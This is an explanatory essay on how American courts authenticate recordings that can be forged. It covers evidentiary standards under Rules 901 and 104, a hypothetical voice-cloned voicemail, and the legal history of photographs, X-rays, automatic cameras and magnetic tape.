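# How Courts Have Authenticated Recordings That Can Be Forged, from Photographs to AI

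## How a court decides whether a recording is genuine

To authenticate an item of evidence at trial, a party must show that it is what the party claims it is. If a lawyer offers a photograph as a picture of a crossroads just after a collision, somebody has to show that it depicts that crossroads at that time. Letters, knives and bags of powder need authenticating too, but recordings are harder because they seem to let jurors see or hear an event for themselves, and forgers have found ways to falsify every medium so far. Mnookin's *Photographic Evidence* dates the frequent use of photographs in American trials to the 1880s. Sound recordings, video and computer files came later. The latest worry is deepfakes, which are images, videos or sound recordings that someone fabricates or alters with generative AI and passes off as genuine.

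The Federal Rules of Evidence are the main American text on the subject. They govern trials in federal courts, and most states have adopted them with their own changes. The offering party (lawyers say "proponent") is the side that wants a recording admitted, and the challenging party ("opponent") is the side that disputes it. An item's foundation is the testimony or other proof that the offering party gives to authenticate it. The factfinder is whoever decides the facts, either a jury or a judge sitting without one.

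According to Mnookin, a photograph must be relevant as well as authenticated, and the danger of unfair prejudice must not substantially outweigh its value as proof. A photograph is relevant if it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less probable. To authenticate it, someone familiar with the scene testifies that the picture is accurate. That witness does not have to be the photographer or have been near the camera.

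### Two standards of proof

Under Rule 901(a), the party offering an item must produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party says it is. This standard is low because the judge decides only whether a reasonable factfinder could make that finding, whatever the judge personally believes.

The Supreme Court explained how such a test works in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), a case about the closely related Rule 104(b). Prosecutors had charged Huddleston over a load of stolen videocassettes and wanted to tell the jury that he had earlier sold some very cheap televisions. Those sales were relevant to whether he knew the cassettes were stolen only if the televisions were stolen too. The Court held that the trial judge considers all the evidence, without judging the witnesses' credibility, and decides whether the jury could reasonably find such a fact more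 likely than not. The judge did not have to be convinced that the televisions were stolen.

The judge decides the facts on most other preliminary questions, which fall under Rule 104(a), such as whether a witness is qualified as an expert, whether a conversation is privileged, or whether a hearsay exception applies. The judge may consider almost anything except privileged material, including evidence the jury could not hear. In *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the standard of proof is a "preponderance of the evidence", which means the judge must find the fact more likely than not.

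The two standards can lead to opposite rulings on the same tape. Suppose a judge has listened to a tape and to everyone who testified about it, and thinks it is 30% likely to be genuine. Under the more-likely-than-not standard, she must exclude it. Under the low standard, she must decide whether a reasonable juror who heard the same witnesses could think it more than 50% likely to be genuine, whatever her own estimate. If one witness says the tape is real and another says it is fake, a reasonable juror could believe the first even if the judge believes the second, so she admits the tape.

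The low standard depends on how much room the evidence leaves for reasonable people to disagree, so it is not simply a lower cut-off, such as 20% or 30%. Suppose the judge also puts a second tape at 30%, this time because no testimony or other proof connects the voice on it with the defendant. Both standards exclude that tape, since no reasonable jury could get past 50% without any evidence. The choice between the standards therefore changes the outcome only when the judge doubts the recording and a reasonable person might not. A dispute over a good fake, with a sincere witness on one side and a flat denial on the other, is very likely to be such a case.

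### Why authenticity goes to the jury

When a judge admits a recording, the judge decides only that the factfinder may consider it, not that it is genuine. The factfinder then decides how much to rely on it, which is called its weight. A party that loses the argument over admissibility can still attack the recording's weight by cross-examining the witness who vouched for it, calling its own expert, and telling the jury that the recording is a forgery.

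*My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead* (Berman, 2026) quotes the traditional reason for leaving so much to jurors, which comes from the 1972 drafters' note to the federal rules. If a party offers a letter as an admission by Y, the letter proves nothing unless Y wrote or authorised it. Jurors who decide he did neither have no reason to give it any weight, so the effect is the same as if the judge had excluded it. A client's confession to his lawyer is different. Jurors would probably believe it and could not forget it even if the judge told them to, so the judge has to rule on privilege before they hear it.

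That reasoning holds only if jurors can spot a forgery, or at least disregard it once it is exposed. The federal rule-makers made this assumption explicit in a note published with the Judicial Conference's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026). They wrote that a lower standard ordinarily suits questions that the jury is as well placed as the judge to decide, with little risk of being misled or prejudiced, and they listed Rule 901 among the examples.

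Jesse Furman, a federal trial judge in New York, chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules. According to the minutes attached to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), he argued in May 2026 that a witness who recognises the people in a video does not enable jurors to tell whether it is a deepfake. He added that jurors would find it hard to disregard a recording of a defendant doing something. Another member answered that forgeries have always been difficult to detect and that trial judges have long experience of handling them. Both could be right. The old rule may have worked tolerably well even for forgeries that neither judge nor jury could detect unaided, provided that there was usually enough other evidence to expose them.

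The note accompanies a proposed amendment to Rule 104. The amendment would write the more-likely-than-not standard, which now rests on *Bourjaily* alone, into the text of Rule 104(a). It would also remove from Rule 104(b) the category of "conditional relevance", evidence that matters only if some other fact is true. Courts would instead decide every question of relevance by asking whether the factfinder could reasonably find the evidence relevant.

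The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objects to the category of conditional relevance because all relevance depends on some further fact, and it calls the distinction "grounded in illogic". The standard for recordings would not change, because the higher standard would apply only where the rules do not provide otherwise, and Rule 901(a) has its own wording. But the drafters of 1972 justified the low standard for authentication by treating it as a case of conditional relevance. Without that category, the justification would rest more on the claim that jurors are as well placed as judges to decide whether a recording is genuine.

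The advisory committee unanimously approved the amendment for public comment on 7 May 2026. Its parent body, the Standing Committee, did the same in June after a minor revision, according to its September report to the Judicial Conference (2026). The text was published on 14 August. Comments close on 15 February 2027, and a public hearing is scheduled for 11 January if anyone asks to testify. Both committees must then approve the proposal again, followed by the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can still block it. It could take effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest.

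### A disputed voicemail

In an invented case, a man sues his former wife in a state that follows the federal rules, and a jury will decide the facts. He offers a voicemail in which a woman threatens to hurt him. His sister, who has known the former wife for years, testifies that she recognises the voice. The former wife testifies that she never left the message and that somebody cloned her voice, using an AI program to generate new speech from samples of hers.

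If the man's former wife did leave the voicemail, it is plainly relevant, and the hearsay rule does not exclude it, because a party's own words can be used against her. Its admission therefore depends on authentication. The man needs evidence from which a reasonable jury could find that she is the speaker. Rule 901(b) lists examples of sufficient proof, and one fits exactly: the opinion of a witness who knows a person's voice, whether from hearing it directly or on a recording. (Another, Rule 901(b)(9), covers the output of a process or system that produces accurate results.) The sister's few sentences are enough. The man does not have to produce the phone, the telephone company's records, or a chain of custody, the record of who held the item from its making to the trial.

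The former wife's denial creates a conflict in the evidence, which is for the jury to resolve. Even if the judge finds her more believable than the sister, notices that the sister has reason to take her brother's side, and puts the chance that the message is genuine at 30%, the judge still admits the voicemail. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the evidence committee, described the same situation with video at the May meeting that Furman reports. He said that a witness who "recognizes" the people on screen is enough today to send the recording to the jury, even against a credible charge of fakery.

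The former wife can challenge the recording again before the jury. Her lawyer can ask the sister how often the two of them spoke, and whether she has ever recognized a cloned voice as a clone. An expert might examine the file. Call records might show that no call went from her phone to his that night, but that would not settle the matter if she could have used another phone. Each of these steps takes money or time, and people in disputes like this often have little of either.

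The sister's testimony is an equally sufficient foundation in law whether the possible forger is a human mimic or someone with a voice-cloning program, but it proves much less in the second case. Some made-up figures show the difference. Suppose that before she testifies there is a 50% chance the message is genuine, and that she would recognise the former wife's real voice 95 times in 100. If the only possible forger were a human mimic who could fool her 10 times in 100, her recognition would raise the probability that the message is genuine to about 90% (95 divided by the sum of 95 and 10). If the forger instead had a cloning program that would fool her 90 times in 100, the same honest testimony would raise it only to about 51%, because a good clone would also sound like the former wife.

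The former wife may still have left the message and be using cloning as a convenient excuse. In that case, if the court demanded more proof and the man had none, the jury would lose the best evidence of a real threat. Any test will let in some fakes or keep out some genuine recordings, and usually both. Under the low standard, courts accept that a good many fakes will be let in and rely on the jury to catch them.

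### What a legal system can change

When a medium becomes easy to forge, judges and legislators can change who must raise doubts about a recording's authenticity, how much proof is needed, what kind of proof counts, and who decides. Each change would affect the voicemail differently.

Today the man must lay a foundation whether or not anyone suspects cloning, but he does not have to address cloning. A legislature could require him to rule it out every time, or it could have courts admit the recording unless the former wife first offers some evidence of forgery beyond her own word. The choice matters a great deal in ordinary cases, where nobody has tampered with the recording, because it determines who pays to prove that.

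The judge thinks there is a 30% chance that this voicemail is genuine. Raising the standard of proof from its current low level to more likely than not, or above 50%, would keep the voicemail out even if the evidence and the rest of the law stayed the same. A legislature could go further and demand the "clear and convincing" proof that American courts already require for some civil claims.

A court can also keep the same percentage but be stricter about the kind of evidence it accepts. It could hold that recognising a voice is no longer enough by itself, and ask for the phone, the carrier's log, an expert examination or a provenance record. A provenance record is data attached to a file, often cryptographically signed, showing the file's origin and later edits. In the voicemail case, this might help more than a higher standard. A judge who finds the sister sincere and doesn't know how good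 cloning programs have become could easily put the likelihood that the message is genuine at 70% and admit it under either standard. The two changes can be combined, as in the draft Rule 901(c) that the evidence committee was holding in reserve in May 2026.

Finally, the law can move the decision from the jury to the judge, or have the judge appoint a neutral expert to advise. That makes sense if judges, who see many disputed recordings over a career, become better at the task than jurors who see one. Moving the decision matters much less where there is no jury. If the man had taken his voicemail to a family court and asked for a protective order, one judge would have decided both whether to admit it and whether to believe it. If she admitted the message but thought it 30% likely to be genuine, she would then find that the former wife never left it, unless later evidence changed her mind.

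## Photographs, X-rays and unattended cameras

American judges first faced these choices with photographs. Louis Daguerre's process became public in 1839, but early cameras needed strong light and a still subject, which ruled out much of what a court might want to see. The first American appeals that mention photographs date from the late 1850s, according to *Ocular Proof* (Carter 2010), a history of photographic evidence in Britain, Canada and the United States.

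In the best known of these cases, *Luco v. United States* (1859), government lawyers used photographs to expose a forgery. Two men claimed about 270,000 acres of California under a grant that Pío Pico, the Mexican governor, had supposedly signed in December 1845. The original grantee had since made his living mending clothes and tinware, and had told nobody he owned the land. The lawyers put photographs of all Pico's signatures from that month's land files on a single sheet, with the disputed signature among them. They made a second sheet for the official seal, and pointed out more than twenty differences between the genuine impressions and the one on the grant. The Supreme Court justices compared the photographs for themselves and agreed that the signature and seal were forged.

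Nobody objected to the photographs, so the Court set no rule about them. The originals were also in evidence in the trial court, where anyone who doubted a copy could check it against the original. Lawyers soon wanted to use photographs that a jury could not check, such as a picture of a missing husband or of a wound on a body that had since been buried.

### The sun as a witness

In the 1860s a Massachusetts court heard a dispute over the will of Sylvia Ann Howland, whose estate was worth more than $2 million. Carter recounts that photographers testified as experts for both sides and contradicted each other. The plaintiff's lawyer argued that nobody could establish the conditions in which they had made their pictures, so any testimony based on the pictures was "hearsay of the sun". Courts usually exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, because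 nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. The lawyer's phrase treated the photographs as statements made by the sun, which could not be cross-examined either.

In *The Legal Relations of Photographs* (1869), an author known only as J.A.J. rejected the comparison with hearsay. J.A.J. argued that hearsay is unreliable because a witness may misreport what somebody else said, whereas a photograph preserves exactly what the apparatus recorded. The article therefore classed photographs as original evidence and rated them above eyewitnesses, who forget and make mistakes. It also recommended photographing witnesses while they testified, to preserve any signs of guilt or innocence in their faces. When an English law journal reprinted the article, its editor told readers that this suggestion seemed to be serious.

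The most famous praise of photographic evidence came from Georgia's supreme court in *Franklin v. State* (1882), which approved the use of a photograph of a murdered man whose throat had been cut. Chief Justice James Jackson wrote, "We cannot conceive of a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun", and expected the picture to be more accurate than anyone's memory. Siegel (2011) points out in *The Similitude of the Wound* that the victim was already buried, so the jury could not inspect the wound itself.

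Other judges considered more carefully how cameras work. Carter cites a New York judge who said in 1871 that a court would have to ask about the lens, the angle, the sensitivity of the plate, the focus and the photographer's skill before it could rely on a picture. The Supreme Court of Texas held in 1877 that photographic copies of documents were fallible and should be used only when the originals were unavailable. Wharton, in *A Treatise on the Law of Homicide in the United States* (1875), warned that photographs, especially of the dead, often fail completely as likenesses, and that pictures of scenery are even less reliable.

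These writers worried mostly about honest error. J.A.J.'s argument did not address fraud, because even if the camera copies faithfully, the photographer can arrange the scene beforehand or alter the plate afterwards. A few months after the article appeared, a New York magistrate spent seven days hearing how photographs could be faked.

### The hearing of William Mumler

In 1861, according to the Photographic Resource Center's *Spiritualism and Spirit Photography*, the Boston engraver William Mumler took a self-portrait while alone in a room and found a second figure on the plate when he developed it. He began selling portraits in which a faint figure, supposedly a dead relative, stood near the customer. He charged as much as $10 and guaranteed results. In 1868 he moved to New York and opened a studio on Broadway, where, as the writer Peter Manseau says in BackStory's *Segment from Haunted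 Histories*, more than 200 portrait photographers were already at work, though none of the others offered spirit photographs. The mayor, A. Oakley Hall, was trying to rid the city of small-time swindlers and sent a marshal to pose as a customer. Police arrested Mumler in the spring of 1869.

Mumler was charged with fraud for selling photographs that he claimed included images of spirits. The American Museum of Photography's *William Mumler* makes clear that the proceeding was a preliminary hearing, not a trial. The magistrate, Joseph Dowling, had to decide only whether the evidence justified sending the case to a grand jury, which would then decide whether to indict.

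The prosecution called photographers to explain how anyone could produce such pictures in a darkroom. Scott, on Oxford University Press's blog, counts nine methods in their testimony and names two. In a double exposure, the photographer exposes the same plate twice, so that a figure from one exposure shows faintly beside the sitter from the other. In combination printing, he prints two or more negatives onto one sheet of paper. One of the witnesses, Abraham Bogardus, brought a portrait of the showman P. T. Barnum with the ghost of Abraham Lincoln, which he had made at Barnum's request. Barnum also testified, saying he had bought some of Mumler's photographs to exhibit. A New York correspondent thought the fakes shown in court were as curious in every respect as Mumler's pictures (*A Swindling Spiritualist*, Grey River Argus, 1869).

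Mumler's side called believers, including a prominent former judge. Charles Livermore, a banker, swore that he recognised his dead wife. Such evidence was weaker than it seemed because, as Scott observes, customers could compare the figure only with their memories and hopes, and a face that was blurred enough could convince someone who wanted to believe. According to Artnet News, a doctor who sat for Mumler in 1863 recognised the ghost as his wife, who was still alive. Another picture appeared to show a woman's brother, who she believed had died in the Civil War, but he later came home.

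Dowling suspected trickery but ruled that the prosecution had not proved it, and he declined to send the case to a grand jury. Later accounts often call this an acquittal. According to Artnet News, the case failed because the prosecution could not prove how Mumler had made the pictures. The photographers had shown nine ways he could have done it, but nobody had caught him using any of them. Mumler went free, but his business never quite recovered, according to Drinks With Dead People's *Have a drink with* (2015), and he destroyed most of his negatives.

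The outcome depended heavily on which side had the burden of proof. Because this was a criminal case, the prosecution had to prove fakery, and its ignorance of Mumler's method counted against it. If a party had offered one of his pictures to prove that a ghost was in the room, general evidence that such pictures were easy to fake would have been a strong reason for doubt, even if nobody knew how Mumler had made that one. But that party would still have had a witness like Livermore, who was sincere, knew the subject well and would swear to the likeness. Courts would soon make this kind of witness central to their test for authenticating photographs.

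### A photograph as a kind of drawing

An English judge had already suggested how to fit photographs into a system built on spoken testimony. In *R. v. Tolson* (1864), a bigamy case, prosecutors had to identify the defendant's first husband, and a witness who had attended the wedding said that a photograph looked like him. Mr Justice Willes told the jury that the photograph was a visible version of the impression in the witnesses' minds, and so was really one more form of the evidence people give when they identify somebody from memory. (The jury acquitted.)

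American judges developed the idea by comparing photographs with paintings. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Udderzook v. Commonwealth* (1874) concerned a murder that grew out of an insurance fraud. Winfield Scott Goss had insured his life for $25,000. In February 1872 his workshop near Baltimore burned down, a body was found in the ruins, and his brother-in-law William Udderzook pressed the insurers to pay. In July 1873 a dismembered corpse was found in a Pennsylvania wood. The prosecution argued that it was Goss, who had been living in hiding as A. C. Wilson until Udderzook killed him. To prove that Goss and Wilson were the same man, the prosecution showed a photograph of Goss to a witness who had known only Wilson.

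Chief Justice Daniel Agnew reasoned that a party could certainly use a painted portrait to identify a man once somebody had proved that it resembled him, and he saw no reason to treat a photograph differently. The photographer and a man who had posed with Goss on the same plate had both vouched for this photograph. No expert had testified that photography was reliable in general, so Agnew took judicial notice of its reliability, accepting it as too well known to need proof. He was also glad that the case did not depend on the picture. Prosecutors also had letters from Wilson in Goss's handwriting and a peculiar ring of Goss's that Wilson had worn.

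New York's highest court stated the theory most fully in *Cowley v. People* (1881). Edward Cowley ran a charitable children's home called the Shepherd's Fold, and a jury had convicted him of wilfully neglecting a boy named Louis Victor. The prosecution had shown the jury one photograph of Louis before he entered Cowley's care and others taken in hospital about two weeks after he left. The photographer swore that the hospital pictures were exact. The house physician agreed that they were true likenesses, except that the boy's position made him look less emaciated than he was. Louis had also been eating properly for two weeks, so the pictures, if anything, favoured Cowley.

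Chief Judge Charles Folger upheld the use of the photographs. He wrote that a witness normally describes a person in spoken words, or in written ones in a deposition. If the witness swears that a photograph is a good likeness, it becomes that witness's description "in another mode of signs". Folger accepted that a photograph could mislead, as a witness could, and said the jury should treat such pictures as aids that the other side could dispute.

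The theory required a witness to vouch for every photograph. Judges had long let witnesses use maps and drawings to clarify their testimony, provided that somebody swore they were accurate. They could admit a photograph on the same terms, as an illustration of what the witness remembered. The witness had to know the scene, but not lenses or chemistry. The challenging party could cross-examine that witness, which weakened the lawyer's complaint about the sun. John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise dominated American evidence law in the early twentieth century, allowed no exceptions. He considered a photograph waste paper unless a person vouched for it: "somebody's testimony, – or it is nothing".

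The rule was settled by the time of Kenner's *Photographs as Evidence* (1905). The cases he collected show what courts needed a witness to establish. In one from Indiana, a horse took fright at a tree stump in the street, ran over an unprotected drop and died. Somebody rolled the stump into a vacant lot, somebody later put it back, and the plaintiff's side then photographed it. The city objected that interested parties had rearranged the scene. The appeal court found no error in admitting the photographs, because there was evidence that the stump was back where it had been. An expert examining them would have found nothing wrong, since the camera had accurately recorded a stump in a street. The photographs could not show whether the stump was in its original place, so the court had to rely on the plaintiff's honesty.

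Courts also disagreed about how closely a photograph had to match the scene as it was at the time of the event. In two cases about deaths at railway crossings, lawyers offered photographs taken after the leaves had fallen. A Connecticut court admitted the photographs in its case and let witnesses explain the difference. An Illinois court excluded those in its case, noting that an amateur had taken them two months after the accident and that the dispute was about what had blocked the view.

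### Mnookin's argument

In *The Image of Truth* (1998), the evidence scholar Jennifer Mnookin explained why judges compared photographs to drawings. She argued that photographs threatened judges because they seemed too good. If a picture could show exactly what happened, a trial would hardly be necessary. *Gaining/Losing Perspective on the Law, or Keeping Visual Evidence in Perspective* (Buccafusco, 2004) summarises her account: judges made the new medium manageable by treating it as an example of an old one. The analogy gave photographs a respectable precedent and protected the primacy of spoken testimony. Mnookin also credits photographs with much of the growth of what lawyers now call demonstrative evidence, exhibits that help a witness explain something.

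She also argues that the analogy did not describe what happened in the courtroom. A surveyor's map shows only what the surveyor noticed and chose to draw, but in a photograph of the same street jurors can find a broken railing that no witness mentioned. Lawyers went to the trouble of getting photographs because they knew this. Siegel likewise writes that a photograph was officially an illustration, no more persuasive than the witness who vouched for it, but in practice it often worked as independent proof.

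Judges wrote the analogy into their opinions, but jurors deliberate in private, so historians have to infer what they made of the pictures from how lawyers and judges spoke about photographs. Still, opinions like *Franklin* are difficult to explain if everyone thought of a photograph as a sort of sketch. Buccafusco took the history as grounds for confidence that judges could adapt to digital images just as smoothly. The history shows that the analogy made photographs easy to admit, but not that juries who saw them reached more accurate verdicts, and later experiments on doctored images give some reason to worry about accuracy.

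### Pictures of things nobody saw

The illustration theory requires a witness who has seen what the picture shows, but X-rays showed things no witness had seen. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and about a year later a judge in Colorado admitted X-ray photographs in a civil case. In his opinion, which Kenner quotes at length, the judge recognized that he was among the first to admit them and urged courts to "throw open the door to all well considered scientific discoveries".

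In an early Tennessee case, a plaintiff used an X-ray to show that his broken leg bones had overlapped as they healed. In another early case, a New York criminal court let a defendant show the jury an X-ray of the metal in the back of the victim's head, which he wanted to prove was a whole bullet and not a fragment, as the prosecution claimed. Both X-rays were useful because nobody could look inside the body and report what was there.

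Courts accepted testimony about how an X-ray was made in place of an eyewitness, as an Illinois case shows. A passenger injured in a collision between electric railway cars claimed that the crash had displaced his heart and thickened its walls. The man who took the X-ray testified that he regularly did such work for physicians, that he had made and developed the negative himself, and that the picture was correct. He had never seen the plaintiff's heart, but he could vouch for his equipment and skill, and he could say that the method usually gave accurate results. The Supreme Court of Illinois held that this was enough. The railway company's own X-ray expert thought the picture was badly taken and of little or no value, but the court said that his criticism was no reason to exclude it and that the jury could weigh one expert against the other.

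Wigmore tried to keep X-rays inside his theory. He argued that once people knew an instrument was trustworthy, a photograph of the images it produced was like any other photograph. Other writers were unconvinced, with good reason. If an X-ray is admissible because the instrument is trustworthy, then the witness is vouching for a machine, and the picture no longer illustrates anything the witness remembers. The same reasoning would admit an ordinary photograph of an event nobody saw, provided somebody could vouch for the camera.

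### The silent-witness rule

California reached that position in two steps, beginning with the California Court of Appeal's decision in *People v. Doggett* (1948). Benjamin and Mauree Doggett, a married couple, ran a photographic business from their rented apartment in Indio. Police searched the apartment for obscene pictures and found photographs that seemed to show the couple having oral sex, which was then a crime in California. No witness had seen the act. Their landlord identified the two people and the room, but said he could not tell whether the pictures fairly represented what had taken place.

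Under the illustration theory the photographs should have been excluded, since there was no testimony for them to illustrate. The court instead asked whether other evidence gave "an equally satisfactory result". The police had taken their own pictures of the apartment the next day, and the furniture exactly matched that in the disputed photographs. The Doggetts had cameras that could take such photographs and a kitchen equipped to develop them. Most importantly, an expert testified that the pictures were not composites or fakes, and that one of the two people in them had operated the camera. He explained his reasons in detail and held to them under cross-examination. The defence offered no other explanation. The court thought this evidence at least as reliable as the usual foundation, which depends on the memory and honesty of a witness who may have a stake in the result.

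Mauree Doggett had also admitted the offence under oath in an earlier proceeding, but the jury could use that only against her, so her husband's conviction rested on the photographs. The court upheld his conviction but reversed both defendants' convictions on a second charge, because the photographs relating to that charge were merely suggestive. The court did not call the photographs silent witnesses, though legal writers already used the phrase. The state's highest court adopted it fifteen years later.

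The Regiscope, which shops used when cashing cheques, photographed the cheque and the customer at the same moment through two lenses. In *State v. Tatum* (1961), a man had been convicted of forgery after cashing somebody else's welfare cheque at a food store in Washington state. The clerk recognised her initials on the cheque and the store in the background of the picture, but she could not remember the transaction. Like the Doggetts' landlord, she could confirm the place but not what had happened there, and nobody else in court could say from memory that the man had presented the cheque. A distributor of the machine explained how it worked. The Supreme Court of Washington upheld the conviction. It required only that some witness give an indication of when, where and in what circumstances the photograph was taken, and that the photograph portray its subject accurately.

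In *People v. Bowley* (1963), the Supreme Court of California finally stated the rule openly. A woman named Joan had taken part in a sexual film and testified that Walter Bowley was the man in it. California law treated her as his accomplice and barred a conviction on an accomplice's testimony unless other evidence supported it. The prosecution argued that the film was that evidence. If Wigmore was right, the film could not support Joan's testimony, because a film she had authenticated was just more of her testimony.

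The court found Wigmore's view incomplete. A photograph could be a mere illustration, but it could also be evidence in its own right of what it showed, as in *Doggett* or with an X-ray. Otherwise courts could not use a photograph of a crowd that happened to capture a crime the photographer had missed, or pictures from a camera triggered when somebody opens a door at night.

The court nevertheless reversed Bowley's conviction. Even if a film might prove what happened in a studio, its authenticity had to be established by other evidence. Only Joan had testified that this film was genuine, so the jury had to believe her before it could use the film to support her testimony. Counting the film as support would allow the prosecution "to pull itself up by its own bootstraps". The Supreme Court of California thus still required a foundation for photographs, even though it no longer held them to the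 illustration theory.

The case also offers a rare view of a jury at work. The jurors plainly used the film to judge whether Bowley was the man in it, rather than to help them understand Joan's testimony. The man in the film had dark grease on his face and a cloth around his hair. After more than two hours of deliberation, the jurors asked Bowley to stand in front of them without his glasses. Forty-five minutes later they asked to see part of the film again, and eight minutes after that they convicted him.

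### Camera, film and custody

Bank robberies turned the exception into routine. In *United States v. Taylor* (1976), robbers had locked everyone in the vault before the bank's camera started, so no teller could say that the pictures matched what she had seen. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit allowed them anyway. None of the witnesses who laid the foundation had been present at the robbery. Between them they covered:

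- how the film had gone into the camera, and what set the camera off;
- the removal of the film immediately after the robbery;
- the chain of custody from then on;
- the developing of the film and the making of contact prints from it.

Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which had taken effect the year before, already provided for this approach. The drafters gave X-rays as a familiar example.

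The list in *Taylor* omits the evidence that had mattered most in *Doggett*, an expert's opinion that nobody had faked the pictures. That omission was reasonable for a bank's film. The bank had no obvious reason to frame a particular stranger, and the film's prompt removal left little time for tampering. A forger would also have had to alter a strip of negatives convincingly. The Doggetts' photographs had no recorded custody before the police found them, but they came from the home of the people they incriminated, who were very unlikely to have forged them.

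The silent-witness rule is much weaker when the only custodian is the person who benefits from the recording. A party who makes a film at home can describe the camera, the developing and the storage flawlessly and still have forged the film. The judge may still send the film to the jury, as in the case of the voicemail and the sister. The bank's lack of connection to the defendant and the difficulty of faking film largely protected the courts in the bank cases, but the rule did not formally require either.

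### What changed, and why

American courts mainly changed the kind of proof they accepted to authenticate photographs. In the 1880s they wanted a witness who knew the scene. By the 1970s they would also accept evidence about a machine and the people who had handled its film. Throughout, the party offering a photograph had to lay the foundation for it, although after cases like *Udderzook* it no longer had to prove that photography works. The courts did not announce a higher standard of proof for photographs. The judge had always decided whether evidence was admissible, and the jury how much weight to give it, but practice varied on the judge's role. In *Blair v. Pelham* (1875), the highest court of Massachusetts treated whether a photograph was sufficiently verified as a question of fact for the trial judge, and refused to review the judge's answer.

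It is less clear whether forgery drove any of this. Carter argues that growing awareness of manipulation in the 1880s made courts more sceptical, and that they came to require a supporting witness to avoid being deceived. An 1886 article, "The Photograph as a False Witness", warned lawyers that although the sun does not lie, a liar may use it as a tool. In *Beardslee v. Columbia Township* (1898), a Pennsylvania court said that photographs in "careless, or inexpert, or interested hands" could seriously misrepresent the original, and that they had to be proved accurate before they could be used as evidence.

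But courts relied on witnesses to authenticate photographs before they became alarmed about forgery. Willes had tied the photograph to human memory in 1864, and the courts in both *Udderzook* and *Cowley* relied on people who swore to the likeness. The worry Folger stated in 1881 was about incompetent photographers rather than dishonest ones. In *Beardslee* itself, the court found that witnesses had supplied the necessary proof, and it let the photograph of the road remain in evidence. None of these opinions cites a forged photograph that had fooled an earlier court. Photographers demonstrated forgery more thoroughly at Mumler's hearing than in any of these cases, but that hearing produced no rule. Courts seem to have demanded a witness more because of the common law's attachment to oral testimony than because of any particular fake.

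In the twentieth century, courts relaxed the demand for an eyewitness because X-rays and automatic cameras were too useful to exclude. At the time, altering a negative well took skill and access to the film. Courts had no proven forgery to react to, though the law reports would not have recorded a forgery that deceived everyone in the courtroom.

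## Sound recordings

In 1905 a Michigan railroad company went to court for the right to run its tracks along a street in Boyne City, and a jury had to decide how much it owed the owner of a hotel opposite. The owner's side used a phonograph in court to play the jurors the noise of trains passing close by. The jury awarded $1,500, and the company appealed, partly over the phonograph evidence.

In *Boyne City, Gaylord & Alpena R.R. v. Anderson* (1906), Justice Blair approved the use of a phonograph to reproduce the sounds of trains. Courts already accepted testimony about telephone calls if the witness had recognised the voice. He thought the phonograph had a stronger claim to be admitted, because a person had testified that the trains made these sounds and a "mechanical witness" then reproduced them. This foundation was much like the one for a photograph. He added that the reproduction was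 too mild to have done the company serious harm.

The opinion does not discuss whether anyone might have faked the noise. Forgery was difficult in any case, because a phonograph cut its groove as the sound arrived, and nobody could remove a word from the groove and close the gap. Outside the courts, the new evidence was mostly a source of amusement. A writer in the trade magazine Talking Machine World (1906) imagined a man suing for divorce and playing recordings of his wife's bedtime scoldings as evidence.

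### Why tape worried judges

Magnetic tape, which came into wide use in America after the Second World War, made recordings easy to edit. It stores sound as a magnetic pattern along a plastic strip, which anyone can cut with a razor blade and rejoin with adhesive tape. If a man says "I never took the money" and somebody removes "never", the tape contains a confession in his own voice. Having a friend identify the voice gives some protection against mimics but almost none against editing, because the voice on an edited tape is still the man's. An examiner might see the joint on the spliced tape, but not on a copy recorded from it on a second machine.

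Witnesses can also check a photograph of an intersection against their memory more easily than they can check a recorded conversation. They may be able to confirm that the signal stood on the left, but few could tell that a sentence was missing from a forty-minute conversation recorded the previous summer.

The best-known American test for authenticating tapes came from the trial of Thomas McKeever and Lawrence Morrison, agents of a dockworkers' union in New York who were charged with extorting weekly payments from a packing company. After the indictment, McKeever kept visiting the company, and he or someone acting for him recorded two of its principals, the brothers Jack and George Ball. Both brothers then testified for the prosecution. McKeever's lawyers said that George had told a different story on tape and asked to play the recording to the jury.

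George Ball listened to the recording through earphones and said he recalled "that conversation". He recognised McKeever's voice, and his brother's in the background, but not his own, and he could not say whether the tape contained the whole conversation. The defence argued that his recollection was foundation enough. Judge Herlands (1958), in *United States v. McKeever*, disagreed, and listed seven facts that the offering party must establish. The explanations after each are not his, but they show what each requirement guards against:

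1. The device was capable of recording the conversation. A poor microphone or a faulty machine can lose or distort words.
2. The operator was competent. A clumsy one may start late, or record over something that matters.
3. The recording is authentic and correct. It might be a tape of some other conversation, or of actors.
4. Nobody has changed, added or deleted anything. This is the requirement aimed squarely at the razor blade.
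5. The offering party has shown how the recording was preserved. Otherwise somebody could have swapped, damaged or edited it before trial.
6. The speakers are identified. A jury might otherwise attribute a stranger's words to the defendant.
7. The people recorded spoke voluntarily and in good faith, without inducement. Someone may say false things under threat, or in return for a promise.

Herlands did not ask for an elaborate technical explanation or expert testimony, and he said he was not suggesting that anything was wrong with McKeever's tape. But he left its accuracy and completeness to the trial judge, as a preliminary question of fact. He contrasted the tape with an earlier case in which a government witness had listened to a conversation over a radio transmitter and described it in court. The other side could cross-examine that witness but not a tape. Critics had made the same complaint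 about photographs, treating the sun as the witness, and Herlands answered it by having the judge examine the recording's history first. Rule 901, which took effect seventeen years later, requires only that a recording meet the low standard.

The list came almost word for word from a Georgia road accident case that Herlands cited. A company's lawyer had used a Dictaphone to record himself questioning the company's agent, Ernest Ford, and wanted to play the recording at trial. Georgia had no precedent. In *Solomon, Inc. v. Edgar*, Presiding Judge Gardner (1955) upheld the trial judge's refusal to let the jury hear it and set out the seven requirements for future cases. He thought of the machine as a way to get testimony before a jury, and he compared the foundation for a recording with the foundation for a confession. That comparison explains why the last requirement concerns duress. Whether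 someone spoke under duress matters for a confession, but a recording of a coerced conversation can still be genuine.

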